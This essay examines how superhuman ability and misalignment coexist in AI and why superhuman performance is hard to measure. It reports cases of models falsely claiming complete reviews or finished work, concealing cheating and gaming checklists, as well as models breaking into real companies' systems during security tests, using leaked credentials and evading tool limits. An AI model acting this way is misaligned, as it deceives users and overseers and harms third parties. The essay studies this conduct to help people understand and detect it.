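# Superhuman but misaligned AI, and the difficulty of measuring superhuman performance

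## What "superhuman" and "misaligned" mean

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than people do. It is misaligned when it tends to act against what its developers or users intend. A system can be both, since "superhuman" describes its abilities and "misaligned" describes how it uses them.

Claude Mythos 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released to a restricted group of users in 2026, illustrates "superhuman". In one test the model received unprocessed biological data and had to work out, for example, which gene someone had disabled or which virus had infected a sample. It scored 46.1% on problems that human experts had failed to solve, according to its system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general release, illustrates "misaligned". In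 *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked Fable 5 to check a billing service's code, which filled 100 files, for security problems. In one run the model opened 41 of the files, told the user it had read the full source, and missed all four defects the researchers had planted.

Both facts are easy to establish here because the biology problems have known solutions and a log recorded which files the model opened. Often nobody has such a record. To call poor work misaligned, a grader then has to know that the system could have done better, which is hard for people to know when the system is more capable than they are.

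### Better than whom, at what, and under what conditions

The word "superhuman" alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides its meaning into several axes, starting with strength, meaning which people the system beats. The choice of people hardly matters in chess, because the best programs are rated about 3700, compared with about 2837 for the strongest human and about 1500 for an average serious player.

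Radiology is a less clear case. CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists in its study but did worse than the fourth. Since very few people are radiologists, it is still better than almost everyone alive at this task. GPT-4's performance on the bar exam also depends on the comparison group. OpenAI's model first drew attention for a score in the 90th percentile. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a re-analysis that put it in the 69th percentile of all test-takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed, which is slightly below average for people who went on to qualify.

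Writers also draw the line for "superhuman" in different places. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, reserves the word for systems far better than the top humans. Arbital's reference page *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* limits it to systems that always win. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played at an estimated rating of 2850 and would meet neither definition.

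Whether a model counts as superhuman also depends on what is measured. The LessWrong essay lists what a claim of superhuman persuasion leaves open: whether the model changed firmly or loosely held views, whether it changed what people said or what they did, whether it could tailor its case to one listener, and whether the listener knew it was a machine. A system might be better than people at raising five-dollar donations but worse at persuading anyone to join a monastery.

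Time, tools and cost also affect how AI compares with people, so any comparison should state them. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where workers on the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk average about 64%. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at roughly $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Costs have changed a great deal since o3.

The way refusals are scored can change a result even more. Fable 5 declines some science questions for safety reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when an older model answered the questions it declined, and 55.56% when the testers counted each refusal as a failure. Someone who saw only the second score would badly underestimate the model's knowledge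 of science.

Anthropic sorted the biology problems by whether experts had solved them, so the experts' score on the hard set is zero by construction and any correct answer beats it. On the problems that experts had solved, Mythos 5 scored 83.9%, so it failed on some that people could do. The model can do things those experts could not, but these scores don't show whether it is a better biologist than any one of them. To be checkable, a claim that a system is superhuman has to specify which people it outperforms, on what measure, and under what conditions.

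### Narrow and general ability

Most true claims of superhuman ability are narrow, covering one task or a small family of tasks. Chess engines, for example, would need new training to cope with even modest changes to the rules. A system with general superhuman ability would outperform people at nearly everything they do with their minds, and is usually called a superintelligence.

Tests designed for people hide this difference, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, to estimate a person's general ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that computer programs have outscored most people on these puzzles since the 1990s. Their designers had built them for the puzzles, so their scores were not evidence that they could solve other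 problems.

Language models are far broader than that, but their abilities are still uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) describes gains in coding, mathematics and long professional tasks, but also judges the model "far from substituting" for the company's own researchers and engineers. A job needs many skills at once, so a model can be well ahead of people on several of them while one weak skill limits how well it does the whole job. Arbital advises against the phrase "human-level AI" because it suggests a human balance of abilities, which no machine is likely to have.

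### Misaligned, unable or unlucky

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, requiring that the system knowingly cause harm against the developers' intent. "Knowingly" here means that the reason for the harm lay in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle have predicted it. If a system tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, the paper classes the harm as a mistake rather than misalignment, because the reason for it lies in the user's surroundings.

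The two definitions differ on whether misalignment requires harm. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues convincingly that harm is the wrong criterion, because an aligned system can do damage by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Worse, "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have endorsed, so after almost any disaster someone can describe the result as unintended. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Everyone at the time might have approved. If transformers later did severe harm, the system would become misaligned in retrospect under a definition based on outcomes. He concludes that the intention has to be fixed in advance, just as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known when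 they did it.

Großmann also argues that human values are too contested and changeable to supply a single target. That is hard to dispute for human values as a whole, but it matters much less for a request with a plain meaning. The billing service audit was such a request, since the prompt asked the model to report how it had scoped its review.

In the sense that best fits these cases, misaligned conduct goes against what developers or users intended beforehand and comes from the system's own dispositions. It need not do harm. In the experiments by Smyth and colleagues, runs that falsely claimed a complete review still caught about 42% of the planted defects, but the claim was false even when a run caught a defect.

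Inability doesn't explain the false report well. The researchers chose file sets small enough to fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and another model opened all 100 files in the same audit. Even if some obstacle had stopped Fable 5 from reading further, it could have said so. Accident doesn't explain the report well either, because the model could see in its own tool records which files it had opened. In 100 runs across five review tasks, Fable 5 opened every file 47 times, admitted to gaps 13 times, left them unmentioned once and falsely claimed a complete review 39 times. The researchers designed the tasks to make thoroughness difficult, so the rate of false claims doesn't carry over to ordinary work, but it does show a disposition to make them under those conditions.

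A model can do all of this without intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues deliberately left intent out of their criterion and compared only the report with the log. A habit of writing confident summaries, learned in training, would be enough to cause a mismatch between the two. Most cases are less clear than this one, and distinguishing inability from misalignment in them requires testing what the model does when it is working at its best.

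### Why one does not fix the other

Ability here means what a model can do when someone gets it to do its best. Alignment concerns which of those things it tends to do. Burden illustrates the difference with people. Most adults are capable of a good deal of harm, but norms and incentives keep most of them from doing it, so knowing that someone could do harm tells you little about whether they will.

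A model's ability limits the kinds of misconduct it can carry out. For example, a model that cannot find a flaw in its test software cannot exploit one. But a very able model may or may not engage in the misconduct it is capable of.

Whether ability and alignment go together in practice is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early signs that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback they receive in training. Smyth and colleagues found no such trend in misreporting. Within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models that had left files unread were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead the user about it.

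The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with the newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.4% and 12.6%. With 475 attempts per model, chance alone could produce the gaps between the three GPT models. The institute thought that cheating depended largely on how developers had trained a model, not on capability alone.

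A later comparison by the security startup Gray Swan supports the same conclusion. It measured reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task, in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the strongest models available cheated least, but the comparison can't establish that their strength was the reason, because the models also come from different companies with different training methods.

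### The vocabulary of grading

All these percentages depend on how the work is marked. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. If a particular virus infected a sample, that is the ground truth even if no expert can identify the virus. The answer key is the list of answers written by a test's makers, and it can be wrong. The grader marks the work, and may be a person, a program that runs the submitted code to see if it works, or a language model, which is then called a judge model. Smyth and colleagues used a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, to decide whether each report had claimed a complete review, and gave it a list of the files the agent had and had not opened.

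A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people want. Burden gives the example of a test that asks whether film reviews are favourable. A program with no grasp of language could do quite well by looking up each film's average rating online. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's approval as a proxy for the good work developers want. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model towards outputs that those people, or a second model trained to predict their preferences, rate highly.

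### When the graders fall behind

Approval and answer keys both rest on human judgement, and Manheim uses chess to show how that judgement can stop being a reliable measure. In 1970, the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have measured progress by grading programs' moves, because they would have spotted the blunders and ranked the programs by their real strength. This method would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later, every leading program was better than the best human, and human grades would have been useless for measuring progress.

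Chess doesn't have this problem because programs can play one another and be ranked by the results. Many fields have no such contest. Manheim considers a model that finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. If doctors wrote the answer key, the model's correct answer would be marked wrong. Someone could check a year later whether the patient fell ill, though Manheim doubts that anyone would. Treatment is even harder to assess, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them, so the patient would never take it and no one would find out whether it would have worked.

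The argument applies where human judgement is itself the standard. Manheim accepts that mathematics is different, because a proof can be checked. Arbital notes that a system can be far stronger than any person and still occasionally make a move that a master can see is wrong. Human graders in that position can still catch some errors, but they can no longer say how good the rest of the play is.

A chess program's designers built it only to win, so a move that puzzles a grandmaster is either a mistake or an insight. A system like the one that audited the billing service may also have done worse work than it was capable of. A grader who cannot tell a mistake from an insight cannot detect this from the work alone.

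## The gap between what a model can do and what it does

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that GPT-3 could give better medical advice than it usually did. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a lot of text, much of it from the internet, so it had learned a lot about symptoms and remedies. It gave sensible advice when questions were worded in certain ways, and Cotra suspected it could do better than the strangers who answer health questions on Reddit or Facebook. But when someone simply described their symptoms, GPT-3 tended to continue the text as a random internet user might have, because its training had rewarded that.

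Anyone who wants the better advice has to get the model to give it, and then recognise it even though the model knows more medicine than they do.

Cotra called models like this "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they are, or could become, better at a particular task than some large group of people, such as Mechanical Turk workers or the users of a programming forum. GPT-3's ordinary health advice may have been no better than a stranger's, so she was not basing the label on a measured score. She was claiming that the right training could bring out better advice than strangers online would give, and she was not comparing the model with doctors.

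Cotra was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, where nobody can write a simple rule that scores answers well enough to train a model. Go is not fuzzy, because a program can check who won, and that was enough to train AlphaGo Zero to beat every human player. She thought driving was mostly not fuzzy either, since a program can measure the distance to other cars or the smoothness of the acceleration. Health advice, summaries and stories are fuzzy, so people have to demonstrate good answers or pick out the better ones. It isn't obvious how a model trained that way would improve beyond the point where those people can recognise better answers.

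In 2020 OpenAI researchers got an encouraging result by training a language model on people's judgements of its summaries of Reddit posts, until its summaries were better than those the posters had written. Cotra thought the training had got the model to use abilities it already had. But people could still judge those summaries well, so the result did not show whether such training would work on tasks where they couldn't, which was the case that worried her.

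### A test with buggy code

Cotra's claim about GPT-3 was a suspicion, but the same year OpenAI researchers found a way to test a similar one about Codex, a model they had trained on public code. Codex writes functions from a user's description in words. When it wrote incorrect code, the researchers wanted to know whether it couldn't write the correct code or could but didn't.

Their definition covers cases in which a user would prefer answer A but the model gives answer B. The model is misaligned if it can give A and can tell whether a user wants A or B. Without the second requirement, a simple misunderstanding would count as misalignment. The researchers offered these conditions as enough to establish misalignment, but not as a full account of it.

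They also define "able". A model is able to do a task if a better prompt, a little extra training or a direct change to its internals will get it to do the task, provided these methods bring out an existing ability and don't teach a new one. A model is also able to do a task if it can do another task that requires the first. For example, a model that can add three-digit numbers can presumably add single digits.

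The researchers applied the definition to 158 short programming problems, which a computer could mark by running the code. They put three solved examples before each problem. Either all three solutions were correct, or each contained a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. The buggy code often ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The prompt never included a solution to the problem Codex had to solve.

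The argument then ran in three steps:

1. Codex's success rate after correct examples showed how well it was able to program.
2. Some of the prompts with buggy examples included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. The researchers assumed that a little training would be enough for Codex to detect this instruction, and concluded that it could tell what the user wanted.
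3. Codex nevertheless wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The instruction helped only a little.

Codex also did worse with no examples at all than with correct ones, so even a clean prompt did not get its best work.

The gap was wider in larger models. The Codex family ranged from 12 million to 12 billion parameters. On the standard version of the test, the smallest model solved 2.0% of problems on the first attempt and the largest solved 28.8%. The researchers expected the misalignment to persist and perhaps worsen as models grew. They may be right, since a larger model should be better at detecting that the code so far is poor and continuing in the same style. But some of the widening is arithmetic, because the score of a model that solves about 2% of problems can fall by only about 2 percentage points.

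### Misaligned or thrown off

OpenAI's researchers raised another possible explanation, that the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that Codex couldn't write good code after seeing them. That would be a failure of robustness, not of alignment. The researchers thought this effect was small, because public code contains many mistakes and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on what the training data probably contained and doesn't measure how much of the drop came from this effect.

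A later experiment shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked several models to finish partly written programs. They took correct solutions, reversed one operation in each, such as changing a plus to a minus, and cut the program off somewhere below the change. One model, CodeGen-2B, succeeded 54.9% of the time when the opening lines were sound and 3.1% when they contained one such error. With no opening lines at all it succeeded 9.3% of the time, so ignoring the faulty lines would have improved its results.

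The Codex experiment is better evidence of a gap between ability and behaviour than the CodeGen one, even though Codex's drop was smaller. The bugs in the Codex experiment were in separate examples, and nothing prevented the model from writing correct code below them. CodeGen's result also looks like misalignment by OpenAI's definition, since the model was able to reach 9.3% and didn't, but the error was in the program it had to finish, and sometimes no reasonable ending could have fixed it.

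Dinh and colleagues also had another model rewrite the suspicious line first, which raised CodeGen's success rate to 24.9%. This figure doesn't measure what CodeGen could have done by itself, because the second model added an ability.

The definition is also harder to apply when a user wants several things at once. Someone asking for code may want it to be correct, short and easy to read. A model that does badly on one of these is misaligned only if it could have done better overall. This difficulty hardly affects the Codex result, because nobody wants a subtle bug. It matters more for health advice, where an answer often can't be both complete and easy to follow.

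### The test applied to newer models

Newer models have replaced GPT-3 and Codex. Developers train these models extensively to follow instructions, so someone who describes their symptoms to one gets an attempt at advice rather than an imitation of a forum post. The same questions apply to these models but can be harder to answer.

A model may not notice a flaw it leaves in its code. The software company Salesforce gave 12 leading models programs that mostly worked but failed on unusual inputs. The models had to decide whether each program was faulty, write a test that exposed the fault and repair it. None could do this reliably. The 173 cases were deliberately hard and came mostly from programming contests, and the exercise did not repeat the Codex experiment. Still, the result means that a subtle bug in a current model's code is weak evidence of misalignment until someone has shown that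 the model could have found it.

Another difficulty is determining what the model believes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), based mostly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that stop before finishing a task and give nonsensical excuses. It reports that it was hard to tell whether the models believed these excuses. The user sees the same message whether or not they do. If a model wrongly concludes that it cannot go on, it has misjudged its own abilities. If it believes the task is feasible and gives an excuse anyway, the case is much closer to OpenAI's definition.

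Smyth and colleagues recorded Claude Fable 5 falsely claiming to have done a complete review. This is a clearer case, because the model often did read every file in other runs and the prompt made clear what the user wanted.

### Doing what it was trained to do

Some people doubted that the Codex result should be called "misalignment". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, praised the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter because it seemed to capture the fear that dangerous systems would know how to do what we want but lack the motivation. A reader objected that Codex had no motivation. OpenAI had trained it to produce the most probable continuation of a text, and the most probable continuation of buggy code is more buggy code. On this view, Codex worked as intended, and people who got good results from such models had learned to treat them as text-continuation engines rather than assistants.

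Shah replied that he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what its training had rewarded. He compared Codex with game-playing programs that exploit a badly written scoring rule. Researchers readily call those programs misaligned, even though they also do what their training rewarded. He added that saying Codex was not motivated to help did not imply that it was motivated to do something else. The reader eventually accepted the term "misaligned".

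Shah's argument is the stronger one. OpenAI trained Codex to predict code because prediction was a practical way to get a useful programming tool. A training objective is a means to what the developers want, and it can fail to achieve that. The objection does rule out the reading that Codex was scheming to sabotage its users, because imitation is enough to explain what it did.

### Whether there is better advice to bring out

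Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised a more serious challenge in the comments on Cotra's argument. He described two extremes. At one, GPT-3 understands medicine well and, when it writes as a forum user, predicts the mistakes such a person would make. Its poor advice is then accurate knowledge with errors added, and the right training could remove the errors. At the other extreme, GPT-3 has learned many things that people say about illness but has no way to tell the good advice from the nonsense. Its apparent ignorance is then real, so someone would have to supply the medical truth from outside, and Cotra's project would be "basically doomed".

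Demski guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between. He also thought that if GPT-3 had hidden medical knowledge, it probably had hidden knowledge of mechanics, chemistry, politics and much else, so "narrowly" was the wrong word.

Another commenter noted that thousands of people describe the side effects of their medicines online, and suggested that a model that learned to imitate them all might pick up patterns no doctor has noticed. Demski agreed that this could happen but doubted that it had much to do with alignment. If researchers discovered such a pattern by studying the statistics of the model's imitations, they would be using the model as a source of data rather than eliciting its knowledge.

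Cotra conceded that her label was awkward. She said she wanted people to align a model at a task where it was better than they were. She was reluctant to describe the whole problem as hidden information, because that description fits medical advice better than writing stories or solving programming puzzles. She was looking for tasks on which weak performance seemed to come mostly from misalignment rather than a lack of ability, and she admitted that both terms were fuzzy.

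The Codex results support Demski's guess, at least for code. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt, but when it made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 72.3% of them. That alone could be luck, since somebody still has to run the tests to find out which attempt works. But OpenAI's researchers also tried choosing the attempt the model had given the highest average probability. In a version of Codex with some extra training, this beat a random choice by 11.6 percentage points on average. So the model's probabilities carried some information about which answers were right, and sampling a single answer did not make full use of it.

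In medicine, we could reasonably test this by training a model briefly on reliable advice about a few illnesses and seeing whether its advice about others improved. If it did, that would suggest the model already had the knowledge. If its advice improved only on the illnesses in the training, the training probably supplied the knowledge. It is hard to decide how much training is too much, and OpenAI's definition specifies only that it should involve far less data than the original training.

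### Looking inside, or asking for honesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's argument. Yudkowsky had no doubt that GPT-3 contained a great deal of medical knowledge, but he was troubled that nobody knew where in the model it was or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for methods that found the knowledge inside the model than for better feedback from outside. Cotra was also interested in looking inside the model, but doubted that the existing tools for doing so would still work once the model used concepts that people don't have. At Yudkowsky and Hubinger's prompting, she relied less on human feedback in stating the problem and asked more directly how anyone could tell that a model was performing as well as it could.

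Hubinger would have preferred researchers to work directly on getting models to say truthfully what they know. Useful medical advice requires a lot of engineering that has nothing to do with alignment, and he feared this would take up most of the effort. Cotra answered that a campaign for honesty would lead people to fix errors anyone can spot, whereas the interesting cases are those where the model knows better than the person checking. She added that some of these cases, such as non-programmers teaching a model to write better code, are not about honest answers. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, though he still worried about wasted engineering.

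There is no settled way to verify that a model is honestly reporting all it knows. A model that does so can give the same answer as one that leaves something out, and a person who knows less than either model has no direct way to tell them apart.

### When nobody knows the model's best

Suppose a model gets *d* answers right in ordinary use and *e* right under the best prompt or training that anyone has found, and that its true ability is *a*. If the methods used bring out ability without adding any, then, chance variation aside,

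*d* ≤ *e* ≤ *a*.

Researchers can observe the gap *e* − *d*, and the true gap, *a* − *d*, is at least as large. An experiment like the one on Codex can therefore show that a model performs below its ability, but not that it performs at its full ability, because someone may later find a better prompt.

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 difficult cases and, in ordinary use, gets 700 right, while a panel of leading doctors gets 600. The model may be unable to do better, or it may be able to get 950 right, in which case 250 patients are receiving a worse diagnosis than it could give them. The doctors' score doesn't show which is true, because it sets no upper limit on what a model can do. If someone then finds a prompt that raises the model's score to 780, the original score was at least 80 below the model's ability, but that ability could still be 780 or 950.

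This assumes that somebody knows the correct diagnoses. Now suppose that the only answer key is the panel's list of diagnoses. Of the model's 700 correct diagnoses, 560 are in cases that the panel also got right and 140 in cases that the panel got wrong. The better prompt produces 80 more correct diagnoses, all in cases that the panel got wrong. For simplicity, suppose also that the model and the panel never make the same mistake, except when researchers tell the model to answer exactly as the panel would.

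| How the model is working | Truly correct | Marked correct by the panel's key |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 700 | 560 |
| Better prompt | 780 | 560 |
| Copying the panel | 600 | 1,000 |

Researchers who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the better prompt had not helped and that the model performed best when it imitated the doctors. They would take 1,000 as a measure of its ability and consider its ordinary answers worse, even though those answers are better for patients.

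The reasoning is circular. Researchers can't call the model's ordinary answers misaligned without estimating what it could have done, and they can't make that estimate without recognising its best work, which takes medical knowledge they lack. OpenAI avoided this problem with Codex because a computer could run the code and mark every answer. Expert graders would also have worked, as long as they were better than the model at the task. Even then, the experts' own scores on the task would not have shown that the model could do it.

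OpenAI's definition seems to let researchers infer that a model has a particular piece of knowledge if it can do a task that requires that knowledge. But critics pointed out that it is hard to be sure what a task requires from the model's answers alone, because the model may have done the task another way. Beth Barnes, who helped write the definition, agreed that the inference needs assumptions about what happens inside the model. She thought a model might even make plans using knowledge that no prompt could get it to state, much as people rely on things they cannot put into words.

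Barnes also proposed a more practical approach, in which trained graders would look only for obvious misalignment, using a list of things that researchers were confident models could or could not do. In 2021 she listed logic with more than a few steps and mental arithmetic with more than a few digits as probably beyond the largest models. Graders who used that list today would excuse failures on these tasks by models that can easily do them. Such a list has to be updated as models improve, and it is hardest to write for abilities that people don't have.

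Evaluators can establish some misconduct without knowing what a model is capable of. For example, if a model says it has read every file and the log shows that it skipped some, its statement is false.

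## Misaligned conduct in today's strongest models

Logs of this kind now exist for some of the most capable models, and they record serious misconduct. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5, which had solved biology problems that human experts could not, strayed outside a security exercise and broke into an unrelated company's database. Other strong models have told users that half-finished work was complete. Investigators found no sign in these cases that a model was pursuing a hostile goal of its own. Confusion may explain some of what happened, but some systems already combine superhuman ability with misaligned conduct.

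### Work that looks better than it is

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model had outscored every human applicant on a two-hour engineering test the company uses in hiring, though the model could choose among several attempts. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, heavily on difficult projects and concluded that both were "pretty misaligned".

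One project was to rewrite a program so that its parts no longer had to wait for one another and could stop partway when necessary. Opus 4.5 wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It also didn't add the ability to stop partway, and it skipped the testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the leftover code as a way to keep the program compatible with older uses. When the researcher asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

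In another case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers and got error messages, but reported that the job was done. In a third, a model merged several attempts at raising a score and described their differences without making clear that one relied on cheating. A researcher wasted time improving the merged version before finding out. When asked directly, the model immediately acknowledged the cheating.

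These quick admissions suggest that the models could report accurately and could tell that the user would want them to, which are the two conditions in OpenAI's definition of misalignment. They don't prove that a model knew about a problem when it wrote its report, because a pointed question may prompt the model to check something it hadn't checked before. The researcher was often unsure whether a failure came from misalignment or a lack of skill. The setup script is one of the clearer cases, since the error messages were visible to the model.

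The researcher also tried to keep Opus 4.5 from stopping early by requiring it to complete a checklist and then write a sentence confirming that it had. Sometimes it wrote the sentence without completing the checklist. It also cited time constraints that didn't exist.

The faults were more common in large or very difficult tasks, in work unlike ordinary software engineering, in work that a program can't easily check, and when agents ran for a long time without supervision. On some tasks of this sort, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time, although the researcher didn't know how well that rate would generalize to other tasks.

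Redwood Research calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the models try to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of doing the task well. The researcher doubted that this was a deliberate plan, and thought it more likely that training had rewarded a mix of habits and that the models then rationalized the convenient conclusion. The suspected cause is training on tasks whose graders couldn't check the work properly.

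Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but some reviewers accepted a misleading write-up even when the researcher had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so a reviewer's score could be a poor guide to real progress. The researcher estimated that, in the worst areas, prompts and reviews tailored to the problem fixed about 80% of one fault and about 50% of a related one.

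This is one person's experience, without a controlled comparison. The researcher said that pushing models to their limits on unusual tasks made the faults more common and more visible, and expected far fewer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Some colleagues had found less overselling in OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex. The account is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a typical user encounters these problems. It is better evidence that the problems exist, particularly since the controlled experiments by Smyth and colleagues support the same conclusion.

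The researcher gave a 70% chance that within a year the faults would be much rarer, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone. Both forecasts apply to tasks as hard for the newer models as the original tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher thought similar misconduct was very likely to persist in work where experts disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

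### Break-ins during security tests

The more serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left them connected. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which a model then broke into real systems:

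- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers around the world use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter that company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs.
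- An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice target, went looking for it and broke into the systems of unrelated organisations.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Mythos 5's known advantage over experts is in biology, and Anthropic considers the research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The two Opus models are successors of the one that beat Anthropic's job applicants. It is less clear how any of these models compares with skilled human hackers. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had outgrown the older hacking tests, but that shows only that the tests had become too easy for them.

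The problem extends beyond one company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first disclosure of the break-ins, mentions that OpenAI had reported nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and identified two forms of misalignment. It calls one "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and the other "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic judged the incidents serious and more severe than anything it had described in its system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment.

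It also reported that each incident involved one copy of a model trying to solve the exercise it had been given. None of the models coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, but it wasn't exhaustive. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed only those.

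### Whether the models were confused

The natural defence of the models is that they didn't know they were attacking anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes this defence, blaming the break-ins on a faulty test that misled the models. The instructions did say there was no internet access and never specified which systems were off limits.

In one of several tests of this explanation on Mythos 5, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its steps. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the instruction that ruled out internet access. A person who had been told that everything was a simulation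 would also interpret the evidence differently.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers resumed runs from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model noted that the target might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%. Yet it carried on in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. If an honest mistake had caused this behaviour, correcting the mistake should have made more difference.

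However, when the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns since then.

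Mythos 5's beliefs are harder to establish. It was more likely to admit that real harm was possible when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27%) than when they didn't (13%). Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translations contained some indication that the surroundings were real. But the tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. The evidence that the model was reckless is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it was lying about its beliefs.

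The research model's conduct looks more like confusion. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a July statement in which Anthropic pointed to this behaviour as what it most wanted to see, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. When researchers later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs, so its original restraint had mostly been luck.

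The same model always gave up soon after losing its target if the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty. This suggests that the test's lack of such an option was partly to blame.

Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the model could reach the company's website. It almost never questioned that assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A human security tester who attacked a company on so little evidence would be negligent, and possibly a criminal, but might not intend to harm the company.

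Misconfigured tests can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

### Milder cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes misconduct by Claude on real websites. In some cases Claude used a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or a password-like token. In others it submitted a sensitive form, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less severe than the break-ins.

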